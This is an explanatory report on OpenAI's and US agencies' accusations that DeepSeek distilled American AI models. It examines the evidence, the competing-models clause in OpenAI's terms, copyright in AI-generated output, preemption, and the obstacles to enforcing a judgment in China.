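# OpenAI's terms of service, copyright and the charge of hypocrisy in the DeepSeek distillation dispute

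## What did OpenAI accuse DeepSeek of, and what do its terms forbid?

In January 2025, the US company OpenAI publicly accused DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, of training its models on answers from OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. Days earlier, DeepSeek had released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best at what seemed a small fraction of the cost. OpenAI's terms of service, which users accept when they open an account, forbid using ChatGPT's answers to build competing models. Many people called OpenAI's complaint hypocritical because the company has itself trained on a great deal of other people's writing without asking, a practice it is defending in court against the New York Times and others.

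Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for the average speed of a train that covers 180 km in two hours, and ChatGPT replies that speed is distance divided by time, so the answer is 180 / 2 = 90 km/h. The question and reply together make one training item. The training program gives the student the question and adjusts the student's numerical parameters to make it more likely to produce ChatGPT's reply, word by word. Over many thousands of items, the student learns the teacher's way of working through problems as well as its answers. This requires access only to the teacher's replies, not to its internal workings. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that run faster and cost less, as SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI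 Models* (2026) explains. OpenAI objects to a rival distilling OpenAI's models.

### The accusations and the evidence for them

People suspected DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models before OpenAI made any accusation. In late December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, the general-purpose model it then used to build R1, and users found that V3 often introduced itself as ChatGPT. Kyle Wiggers reported in TechCrunch that it did so in five of eight tries in one user's test. In *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, Nolan (2025) traces the rumours of distillation to V3's release.

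The slip is weak evidence of deliberate copying, because one would expect much the same behaviour from a model trained on a carelessly filtered web crawl. Unless developers train a language model to identify itself correctly, it gives whatever answer its training text makes likely. Since late 2022, people have posted enormous numbers of ChatGPT conversations on forums, blogs and code repositories, and many include ChatGPT's statement of its name and maker. A company that only crawled the web in 2024 would have collected plenty of them. Other models have made the same kind of mistake. Wiggers noted that Google's Gemini, when addressed in Mandarin, sometimes claimed to be a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. A developer distilling ChatGPT on purpose would also have good reason to delete every line containing the name, which is easy to do.

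R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and its main rival was OpenAI's o1. On 28 January David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge out of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's statement a day later was more guarded. According to Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output*, a spokesperson said the company was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models" and would share information as it learned more.

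Neither Sacks nor OpenAI published any evidence. Sacks gave no details, and OpenAI declined to provide them when Nolan asked. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* recounts the most specific claim from this period. In 2024, security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and investor, saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data out through OpenAI's API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model. Such heavy traffic fits the charge, but a developer can have other uses for that many answers, and the public has never seen the records.

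OpenAI hid o1's full chain of reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it from the replies. Nolan thought the visible, step-by-step replies might still have been enough to train a rival model. He also said OpenAI would struggle to prove what DeepSeek had done without seeing DeepSeek's internal data.

A year later, OpenAI made firmer accusations in a memo sent on 12 February 2026 to the House Select Committee on China, which studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of US laboratories and said it had detected new methods of disguise, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. It dropped its earlier "may have" and wrote that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from US models automatically.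 OpenAI released the memo to the public, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026).

OpenAI holds the account records, so its claims about what those accounts did deserve some weight, though it has a stake in the dispute. Even if accurate, the claims cover only the collection of answers. They don't establish which DeepSeek model was trained on the answers or how much it improved. Just Security, which wants sanctions against DeepSeek, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure the gain from any one distillation campaign.

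Anthropic, the maker of the rival model Claude, made a similar accusation in the same month. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax alone, so most of the total does not concern DeepSeek.

The US government later made similar accusations. In an April 2026 memo to federal agencies, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" distillation (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies. The agencies wrote that the companies had extracted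 billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) since at least late 2024, and that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy (quoted in CyberScoop, *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*).

The agencies discuss DeepSeek at the greatest length. They say that it ran an organised campaign from late 2024 and used the results to train both V3 and R1. They list the teacher models as four versions of Claude, previews of Google's Gemini 2.5, several variants of GPT-4, GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4. They also say that DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training V3 is misleading because it leaves out "the true cost of the data acquired through extensive malicious distillation". DeepSeek's technical report had said that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

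Of the models on the list, only those in the GPT-4 family are old enough to have been used to train R1, which DeepSeek published in January 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model listed, that February, and Grok 4 and GPT-5 followed in July and August. The agencies may have in mind the revised versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek issued later in 2025, in which case the advisory supports a charge about DeepSeek's later models better than it supports the original one.

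The agencies' public attributions consist of model names, dates, types of capability, rough volumes and a general description of how the companies got around access limits. No outsider could use these details to trace a particular DeepSeek model back to particular ChatGPT answers. The agencies are even more tentative about Beijing's role, saying the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld rightly reads this as an inference and a weaker claim than state direction.

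### DeepSeek's account

DeepSeek and the other five companies named in the advisory did not respond to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

The closest DeepSeek has come to a reply was in September 2025, when the journal Nature published a peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper, together with the referees' comments and DeepSeek's responses. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It attributed R1's ability to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check and training strengthens the habits that led to correct answers, so no teacher has to supply the reasoning. DeepSeek said the training text for V3,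 the model underlying R1, came from ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models and that V3 might have acquired knowledge from them indirectly, but said it had not included such material on purpose.

This explains the ChatGPT slip well. The part about reinforcement learning also has some outside support. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face and one of the referees, told Nature's news team that he could not be certain R1 had used no OpenAI examples, but that other labs' attempts to repeat the method suggested it worked well enough without them. His comments make the denial plausible but do not prove it. DeepSeek published R1's weights, the parameters needed to run the model, but not the data used to train it.

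In written testimony to the House committee in April 2026, Mahmood cited a paper in which DeepSeek described using "external data" to improve R1. That phrase covers far more than ChatGPT's answers and is not an admission. The Nature paper also does not refute the February 2026 memo, since a company could have trained R1 honestly and begun to distil afterwards.

### The wording of the ban

The agencies wrote that DeepSeek and the others gained unauthorised access, "consequently violating U.S. AI companies’ terms of use", as quoted in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Their complaint therefore depends largely on what those terms contain.

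OpenAI has two main contracts. The Terms of Use cover individuals who use ChatGPT, and a business agreement covers companies and developers, including everyone who uses the API. In both, "Output" means what the models return to a user. Under both, OpenAI gives the user whatever rights it has in that Output, so the ban restricts what people may do with text that, as between them and OpenAI, belongs to them.

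The terms in force for individuals when V3 appeared were OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2024), effective 11 December 2024. Among other prohibited conduct, a user may not "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output" or "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI" (the competing-models clause). After a year of public accusations, OpenAI kept the whole list of prohibited conduct word for word in its *Terms of Use* (2026), effective 1 January 2026.

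The clause was already in OpenAI's terms of 14 March 2023 (OpenAI, 2023), some months before DeepSeek was founded, so OpenAI did not write it with DeepSeek in mind. Those terms also banned automated extraction "except as permitted through the API". The later consumer terms have no such exception, because by then API customers had a separate contract.

That contract is the more important one for this dispute, since anyone gathering answers by the million would sooner write a program than type into a chat window. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), apparently still in force in late 2024, barred customers from using Output to develop AI models "that compete with our products and services", and then listed two things they could do. On 31 May 2025 OpenAI replaced these terms with a new contract, as a post on its developer forum, *New OpenAI Services Agreement*, records. In the May 2025 text of OpenAI's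 *Services Agreement* the ban applies "except for a Permitted Exception", and a definition at the end sets out what that means:

- A customer may use Output to develop models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", provided it does not distribute them or sell them to others.
- A customer may use Output to fine-tune or customise models that OpenAI itself provides for the purpose.

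A shop could therefore use ChatGPT's answers to train a program that sorts its email into orders and complaints, as long as it didn't share the program. R1 fits neither exception because it is a general-purpose model and DeepSeek made it freely available to the public. The two exceptions are substantially the same as in 2023, though OpenAI moved them into a definition and added the words "or customize". OpenAI has since reissued the agreement, effective 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' contracts.

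The ban on extraction is less restrictive in the business agreement than in the consumer one. API customers normally send requests by program, and OpenAI forbids them only to extract data "other than as permitted through the Services", so a high volume of requests would not by itself breach the ban. The conduct that OpenAI described to Congress could breach other provisions, including the bans on getting around rate limits or protective measures, trading API keys, and using the services outside supported countries, which do not include mainland China.

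The agreement also prohibits "model extraction or stealing attacks", and whether that covers distillation could be argued either way. Security researchers often use "model extraction" for copying a model's behaviour through its answers, which would include distillation. But OpenAI lists the phrase in its definition of reverse engineering, beside attempts to discover source code and underlying components, and distillation reveals neither.

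Neither contract defines "compete". This hardly matters for DeepSeek, which offers a chatbot and an API much like OpenAI's, but it matters a good deal to a university group that releases a free model, or to a company that trains a medical assistant a year before OpenAI launches one. The contracts also don't specify when to judge whether two models compete, so the ban widens as OpenAI's business does. "Develop" is vague too. It plainly covers training on ChatGPT's answers, and it probably covers having one model grade another's attempts during training, which is how Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude. It is unclear whether it covers testing a finished model against ChatGPT.

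OpenAI's terms define "Output" narrowly, as what the services return in response to the user's own input. The business agreement adds that answers generated for other users are not the customer's Output. OpenAI says DeepSeek's employees collected answers through accounts, and the competing-models clause closely describes that conduct. DeepSeek says V3 merely absorbed ChatGPT text that strangers had posted on the web. If so, that text was never DeepSeek's Output, and the clause as worded does not seem to cover it.

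## Does anyone own the copyright in ChatGPT's answers?

Under US law, probably nobody owns the copyright in a typical ChatGPT answer. If anybody does, it is the user who asked the question, not OpenAI. Ownership matters because a copyright, unlike a contract, binds people who never agreed to it. If OpenAI owned the answers, it could object even to a company that had only found them on the web, which is how DeepSeek says ChatGPT's answers got into V3's training data.

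### The machine and its maker

US copyright law protects "original works of authorship", and the courts and the Copyright Office, the federal agency that registers copyrights, interpret "author" to mean a human being. In the leading case on AI, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied in 2019 to register a picture made by the Creativity Machine, an image generator he had built, naming the machine as sole author and himself as owner. The Office refused, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025).

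The Copyright Act does not define "author", so the judges looked at what the rest of the Act assumes about authors. It assumes that they can own property, have heirs, sign documents and form intentions, and their copyright lasts for their lifetime plus 70 years. Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools. The judges thought that the Act as a whole makes sense only if authors are people, though they did not make any single feature a requirement (someone without children can still be an author).

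Thaler also relied on the work-made-for-hire rule, which treats an employer as the author of what its employees create. The D.C. Circuit answered that the rule covers only works made by humans, and no human had made the work in Thaler's case. OpenAI therefore could not claim copyright in ChatGPT's answers by calling the model its employee.

On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's case, according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026). The refusal left the appeal ruling in place but did not endorse it. The Court can still take up the question in another case, as Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) points out.

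The ruling leaves open whether the developer of an AI system could be the author of what it generates. Thaler eventually argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the judges refused to consider this since he had not raised it before the Copyright Office.

OpenAI would still have a weak case. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a photograph because the photographer had posed the sitter, arranged the costume and drawn out the expression. OpenAI's engineers are closer to the camera's manufacturer. They shape ChatGPT's general behavior, including its tone, but they do not know what a user will ask and do not choose the sentences in the reply.

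### The user who wrote the prompt

On 29 January 2025, the day OpenAI made its first statement about DeepSeek, the U.S. Copyright Office published *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2*. The report concluded that with current technology a prompt alone does not make the user the author of the result. It said that prompts "essentially function as instructions that convey unprotectible ideas", and copyright covers the expression of an idea but never the idea itself.

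The Office drew on older disputes between people who commission work and people who carry it out. A charity ordered a sculpture and gave the sculptor detailed suggestions, but those suggestions did not make it an author. Someone who told a printer exactly how to rescale and relabel a set of maps was the maps' author, because the printer only carried out the instructions. The Office considers a chatbot much more like the sculptor than the printer.

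The Copyright Office illustrated this by prompting Google's Gemini for a photo of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, with a long string of photographic effects. Gemini's image omitted some of the requested details and included others the prompt hadn't specified, such as the cat's breed and pose and a human hand holding the newspaper. The same prompt produced a very different cat the second time. According to the Office, rewriting a prompt hundreds of times doesn't earn copyright in the result either, because each attempt still leaves the output to chance and US copyright does not reward effort.

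The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag disagree. They told the Office that a person should count as the author if their instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their own original conception. The Office accepts that better tools might one day give users enough control to count as authors. The lawyers Hulse, Newby and colleagues also note in *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection* that the Office's opinion does not bind the courts in an infringement suit.

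This disagreement matters more for artists than for distillation. When a user gives the model a maths problem and asks for the working, the model writes almost every word of the answer, so the user would probably not be the answer's author even under the professors' test.

A user can still add something that copyright protects. If a novelist uploads a first-person story and has ChatGPT rewrite it in the third person, the novelist keeps the copyright in whatever survives of the original. Copyright can also protect creative edits to an answer, or a creative selection or arrangement of many answers. The Copyright Office registered a comic book on this basis, covering the human-written text and the arrangement of text and pictures but not the AI-generated pictures. By January 2025 it had registered hundreds of works containing AI material, in each case only for the human part.

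### What OpenAI gives away

Even if a court found that OpenAI originally owned the copyright in ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI's own contract would be an obstacle to claiming it. In its consumer terms, OpenAI states that "as between you and OpenAI" the user owns the Output, and assigns to the user "all our right, title, and interest, if any, in and to Output".

The words "if any" mean that OpenAI transfers whatever rights it has without claiming to have any. "As between you and OpenAI" settles ownership only between those two, so the user has no assurance against a better claim from someone else, such as a newspaper or a novelist. "Assign" means that OpenAI transfers ownership, whereas a licence would have let it keep the copyright and attach conditions to its use. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same assignment, as does its business agreement, which makes the customer the owner of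 "all Output".

In its terms of March 2023, OpenAI assigned users its rights in the answers "subject to your compliance with these Terms", so it could have argued that a user who broke the ban on building competing models never received those rights. By November 2023, OpenAI's business terms assigned the rights without that condition, and those terms apparently still applied to API customers when DeepSeek released V3. Someone who breaks the current terms breaches the contract but, on the plain wording, still owns the answers.

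If a customer lied about who they were to get a contract, OpenAI might ask a court to cancel both the contract and the assignment in it. But OpenAI would recover only the rights it had before the assignment, which are probably none, and it would undercut its complaint that the customer broke the contract. Law360's *Is AI Distillation By DeepSeek IP Theft?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about the assignment: OpenAI likely holds no copyright in the data, even with good evidence that DeepSeek extracted it.

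### An example: 100,000 answers

In a hypothetical case, a company collects 100,000 ChatGPT answers through its own API account and trains a model on them. Its staff wrote a few thousand of the prompts, and a program made the rest by changing the numbers in school maths problems. One answer repeats several paragraphs of a newspaper article that OpenAI had used in training.

Probably no one could sue for copying the answers themselves, because no human wrote them. If a court found a copyright in them, the assignment in OpenAI's terms would give it to the company that did the copying. Many of the answers would get little protection even if a person had written them. Copyright does not cover facts or methods, so no one can copyright the rule that speed is distance divided by time, or the habit of checking a result by working backwards. A developer who distils a model largely wants to copy such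 methods.

The U.S. Copyright Office accepts that a sufficiently creative prompt can have its own copyright, though this does not extend to the answer. A long fictional scenario might qualify, while "Find the average speed of a train that covers 180 km in two hours" almost certainly would not. Here the company's staff wrote the creative prompts, so the company would most likely own them, and OpenAI's terms let users keep their rights in their input. If the company had copied the maths problems out of a textbook, the publisher might have a claim, at least over the wording.

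A collection of ChatGPT's answers could also be protected by copyright as a whole, as an anthology is. In 1991 the Supreme Court refused to protect an ordinary alphabetical telephone directory because compiling it had taken work but no creativity. A file of every answer ChatGPT returned would probably be unprotected for the same reason. But if an editor had picked the 100,000 most instructive answers out of a million, the editor or their employer might own a copyright in that selection and could sue a rival who copied the whole file. That copyright would not cover any single answer, and OpenAI would not own it because OpenAI did not make the selection.

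The newspaper article may be the basis for the clearest copyright claim in the file, even though almost all of the file is ChatGPT's words. The article's publisher owned the copyright before OpenAI trained on it and still owns it after ChatGPT repeats it, so OpenAI cannot assign it to anyone. The publisher could sue the company for copying those paragraphs after registering the copyright, as US law generally requires of domestic owners. The company would probably plead fair use, much as OpenAI does against the New York Times.

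If the company had collected the same conversations from public forums, the people who posted them would own any rights in their prompts and edits, and OpenAI's copyright claim would be no stronger.

### Weights, secrets and locks

OpenAI might argue instead that DeepSeek copied the model rather than its answers. The law is unsettled on whether anyone can hold a copyright in a model's weights (its numerical parameters). Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, suggest that a court could treat the weights as purely functional, which would put them outside copyright. Human authorship is also a problem, because a training program sets the numbers, not a person.

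Even if OpenAI owned a copyright in its weights, a company that distils ChatGPT never sees them. It trains a separate model, the student, which has its own weights and may be built quite differently from the teacher. Hulse and colleagues consider the argument that the student is still a derivative of the teacher, as a film is of a novel, but doubt that the two models would share enough expression for the argument to succeed.

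A trade secret claim would not require OpenAI to own a copyright. US law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and the other side obtained it by improper means. Such a claim would be difficult because OpenAI shows ChatGPT's answers to anyone who asks, and federal law does not treat reverse engineering as improper in itself.

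OpenAI has some basis for a trade secret claim, because lying to gain access can count as improper means and OpenAI deliberately hid o1's full reasoning. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a bot to take millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be trade secret theft, even though anyone could look up a single quote. But those quotes came from a database its owner had already compiled. ChatGPT's answers don't exist until someone asks for them, so OpenAI would have to identify some other secret that the answers revealed. In March 2025, Law360 described a trade secret claim as unpromising, noting that OpenAI had given no specific evidence that DeepSeek illegally accessed secret data.

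The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids people to bypass technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. OpenAI says that DeepSeek's employees got around its access restrictions, but if the answers have no copyright, the ban does not cover a lock on them. OpenAI could reply that its restrictions also guard its software, which copyright does protect, but a user who evades a usage limit gets more answers and no code.

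Hulse and colleagues think patents are more promising. A company that invented a new kind of teacher model could try to patent the process of generating answers with it and training a student model on them. The company would then have to prove that a rival's model came from that process, which may require watermarks that survive training. Law360 doubts that OpenAI has patents covering model outputs alone.

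### Britain and China

A few countries might give ChatGPT's answers more protection. In the United Kingdom, section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers computer-generated works that have no human author. The legal author is whoever made the "arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" (quoted in Mondaq's *UK Government Report on Copyright and AI Concludes More Evidence Is Needed*), and protection lasts 50 years.

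OpenAI could argue that it made those arrangements by building and running the model, and a user could argue that they made them by typing the question. The U.S. Copyright Office reported in 2025 that no court had yet applied the section to AI. The outcome would hardly matter to OpenAI, since it assigns its rights in the output to British users too.

The UK government would prefer to remove the section but will keep it under review, the copyright blog IPKat explained in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, after the government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared in March. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) expected the government to gather more evidence before deciding.

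Chinese law matters more to this dispute, because courts generally judge copying by the law of the country where it took place, and DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that a picture made with the image generator Stable Diffusion was protected by copyright, and that the user was its author. The user had chosen more than 150 prompts and then made further changes, which the judges took as evidence of personal expression. The U.S. Copyright Office would probably have refused registration on similar facts, and it notes that the ruling does not bind other Chinese courts.

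In an earlier Chinese case, in 2019, a court in Shenzhen protected a stock market report that the internet company Tencent had produced with its Dreamwriter software. The court treated Tencent as the owner because the company's staff had selected the data and set up the templates. OpenAI's staff do nothing comparable for an individual ChatGPT answer. Under the Beijing ruling, any copyright in answers that DeepSeek's employees had worked hard to elicit would belong to the employees or to DeepSeek.

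## Could OpenAI enforce its terms against a company in China?

OpenAI might win a breach-of-contract case in the United States against whoever opened the accounts. It would have trouble proving a large loss, and more trouble collecting damages in Hangzhou. As of early December 2026, there was no well-documented report of an AI company suing anyone over a competing-models clause.

OpenAI probably has no copyright in ChatGPT's answers, so its main claim is breach of contract. Since a contract binds only those who agreed to it, that claim depends heavily on how DeepSeek got the answers.

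### Accounts, resellers and web pages

If DeepSeek's own employees opened accounts and collected answers, OpenAI could sue the company directly. Proving that a contract existed would be fairly easy. Henderson and Lemley explain that most US courts enforce online terms if the site gives users reasonable notice of them. OpenAI would then have to show that the employee acted for DeepSeek. Anyone who accepts OpenAI's business agreement on behalf of an organisation promises that they have authority to do so, but if an employee signed up under a false name, DeepSeek could deny any involvement. OpenAI could reply that a company that knowingly uses the answers has also adopted the contract.

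OpenAI would find it harder to prove that the answers were used to train a competing model, because its records cover only their collection and any ChatGPT phrases in V3 could have come from the web. It would have better evidence if a DeepSeek model repeated a peculiar answer that ChatGPT had given only to the suspect accounts. OpenAI could look for such matches without DeepSeek's help, since R1's weights are public.

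DeepSeek could also have bought access from a reseller. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) cites experts who say that distillation campaigns use hundreds of burner and resold accounts. The reseller would be in breach, because OpenAI forbids customers to resell access to an account and holds them responsible for everything done under it. But the reseller may be a small business with little money, and DeepSeek may never have accepted OpenAI's terms. To hold DeepSeek liable, OpenAI would have to prove either that the reseller was acting as DeepSeek's agent or that DeepSeek knew of the contract and deliberately induced the reseller to break it.

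If DeepSeek only crawled web pages where other people had posted ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI has no contract claim against it. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), which Henderson and Lemley cite, a federal judge in California rejected Meta's contract claim against a company that had scraped public Facebook and Instagram pages without logging in. The people who posted the answers probably did nothing wrong either, since AI companies generally let users share them.

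### Does copyright law override the contract?

Even a customer who clearly agreed to the clause may have a defence in preemption. Contract claims arise under state law, and federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims or conflict with the aims of copyright law.

Henderson and Lemley made the argument in December 2024, before OpenAI accused DeepSeek. Congress gave copyright owners the exclusive right to copy their works and to make new works from them, and it barred the states from creating equivalent rights. It also left some material, such as facts and ideas, free for anyone to copy. If ChatGPT's answers are free in the same way, a contract that stops people from copying them into a training set recreates the right that Congress withheld. Many courts apply preemption to uncopyrighted material too, since a company would otherwise have more power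 over text it didn't own than over text it did. OpenAI therefore could not avoid preemption by pointing out that the answers have no copyright.

Courts usually ask whether the state-law claim requires proof of an extra element, beyond copying, that makes it a different kind of claim from copyright infringement. They disagree about whether a promise is enough.

The best precedent for OpenAI is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD sold a database of telephone listings on CD-ROM, with a licence that limited the cheap version to non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought that version and sold access to the listings online. Copyright did not protect the listings, but the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, enforced the licence. It reasoned that contract rights are not equivalent to copyright, because a contract binds only its parties while copyright binds everyone. By that reasoning,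 copyright law overrides almost no contracts.

The Second Circuit, in New York, took the opposite approach in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of breaching its terms by showing the site's transcriptions in search results. Genius didn't own the lyrics. The judges held that its contract claim was an attempt to control copying, so federal law preempted it. The ruling was a summary order, which does not bind later panels.

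In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge William Alsup of the federal trial court in San Francisco considered more broadly whether enforcing the contract would obstruct the aims of copyright law. X, formerly Twitter, had sued Bright Data for scraping and selling public posts. Alsup found that X was trying to exclude others from using posts it held only under a non-exclusive licence, to override fair use, and to restrict the use of material, such as user names, that Congress had left free of copyright. He objected to X using standard terms to impose a private copyright system on hundreds of millions of people, and distinguished this from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties.

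Henderson and Lemley think that *Genius* is almost exactly like distillation and that OpenAI's clause has every fault Alsup found. The comparison is good but not perfect. Anyone could read Genius's lyrics and X's posts, whereas a ChatGPT answer doesn't exist until a customer asks for it. OpenAI can therefore argue that it is selling a service on conditions, not restricting access to public information. DeepSeek is also a sophisticated company, though it would have accepted the same standard terms as everyone else.

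A ban on competition is more vulnerable to legal challenge than OpenAI's other restrictions. The competing-models clause protects OpenAI's market, much as a copyright would, whereas a rule against impersonating people with ChatGPT protects their privacy and reputation, which copyright law does not cover. The ban may also raise antitrust problems, because courts give companies wide freedom to turn customers away but are more suspicious of a supplier that deals only with people who promise not to compete. California also prohibits by statute contracts that restrain lawful business, although its courts weigh the actual effect on competition when the agreement is between businesses. OpenAI could fairly reply that DeepSeek remains free to build a rival to ChatGPT by other means.

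An article by lawyers in Law360 presents contract law more favorably, but it is comparing it with copyright, patents and trade secrets, which offer OpenAI very little.

### Deceit and computer misuse

OpenAI's best case would focus on how DeepSeek got access. OpenAI does not offer its services in mainland China, so an employee there would normally have had to disguise their location, and perhaps their identity, to open an account. A fraud claim requires proof that OpenAI relied on a lie, which distinguishes it from a copyright claim much more convincingly than a promise not to copy would. Preemption is also a weak defence to claims based on the bans on trading API keys and evading usage limits, because those bans don't concern copying.

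These claims are worth less money, however. If a customer in Hangzhou pretends to be in Singapore and pays the normal price for every answer, OpenAI has lost little from the lie itself. Any large loss would come from the competing model, and claiming for that would bring back the argument about copying.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking statute, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what is authorised. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who looked up a number plate in a police database in return for money didn't violate the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his motive. By the same reasoning, a customer with a valid account who trains a rival model on OpenAI's answers has broken a contract but hasn't violated the CFAA.

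A claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) would be stronger if OpenAI had already cut off DeepSeek's access. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that people who return through false accounts or proxies after a provider cuts them off could face civil or even criminal liability. He cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which the Second Circuit upheld the convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. OpenAI would need to show that it had revoked access and that the same people came back. Damages would be modest, since the CFAA mainly compensates for the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion, not for sales lost to a competitor.

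### What OpenAI could win

The accusations about V3 and R1 concern conduct in 2024, before OpenAI issued its May 2025 business agreement. That agreement excludes disputes that arose before an update, although its arbitration section purports to cover disputes from before the agreement existed. The remedies below would therefore apply most clearly to API use in the last seven months of 2025, which may include part of the conduct that OpenAI described to Congress in February 2026. California allows four years to sue on a written contract, so OpenAI still has time to sue over the 2024 conduct.

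Under the May 2025 agreement, California law applies to customers outside Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Claims for damages go to a single private arbitrator, who sits in San Francisco or hears the case remotely. The arbitrator would probably decide the preemption question. US courts rarely overturn an award for a mistake of law, and the award would set no precedent. OpenAI may still ask a court for an injunction to stop "unauthorized use or abuse of the Services".

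The agreement also limits what OpenAI can recover. Suppose a customer pays OpenAI $300,000 over twelve months, trains a rival model on the answers, and costs OpenAI $40 million in lost profits. The agreement normally bars claims for lost profits but allows them when a customer breaks a group of restrictions that includes the competing-models clause, so OpenAI could claim the $40 million. But a separate provision, which has no exception for those restrictions, caps each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. That would limit OpenAI to $300,000.

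The cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. OpenAI would argue that a planned campaign using false identities was wilful misconduct, while DeepSeek could reply that a deliberate breach of contract does not automatically qualify. Spreading the work over 1,000 accounts that paid $300 each would make little difference, because the 1,000 caps would still add up to $300,000. To rely on the cap, DeepSeek would have to accept that it was the customer, which it might prefer to deny.

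Even without a cap, OpenAI would have to prove its loss. California courts generally award damages for what the claimant lost, not for what the other side gained, and they do not award punitive damages for breach of contract alone. Some customers may have left OpenAI because R1 was cheap, but OpenAI would have to show how many of them would have stayed if DeepSeek had trained R1 without ChatGPT's answers.

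### Collecting in China

As far as the public knows, DeepSeek keeps most of its staff, computers and money in China, so OpenAI would probably need a Chinese court to enforce a US ruling.

The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's court judgments. Chinese courts can still enforce a foreign judgment on the basis of reciprocity, and in 2017 a court in Wuhan did so for a money judgment from a Los Angeles court. Chinese courts may refuse if the defendant did not receive proper notice of the case, which could be a problem if DeepSeek did not appear and OpenAI won by default. An injunction would be harder to enforce than an order to pay money.

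There is a better legal basis for enforcing arbitration awards. China and the United States both belong to the New York Convention of 1958, which requires courts to enforce foreign awards unless one of a few exceptions applies. A Chinese court could not refuse merely because it disagreed with the arbitrator about California law, and a lower court can refuse only with approval from higher courts, ultimately the Supreme People's Court. The convention has more than 170 members, so OpenAI could also pursue any assets DeepSeek held in other member countries.

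But the convention requires a valid arbitration agreement. If an employee accepted OpenAI's terms under an invented name, DeepSeek could tell the Chinese court that it never agreed to arbitrate. It could also object that a notice emailed to a fake account never reached it, or invoke the exception for awards that violate public policy. Chinese courts have seldom relied on that exception, but they might be more willing to in a politically charged case against one of the country's best-known AI companies.

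Evidence would be another obstacle. China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to get official approval before giving foreign courts data stored in China, and DeepSeek's training records are presumably stored there. OpenAI could instead try suing in China, where unfair competition law has expressly banned obtaining a competitor's data by fraud or by evading technical protections since October 2025. But it would have to explain why its contract's choice of San Francisco courts did not apply, and what harm it had suffered in a market it does not serve.

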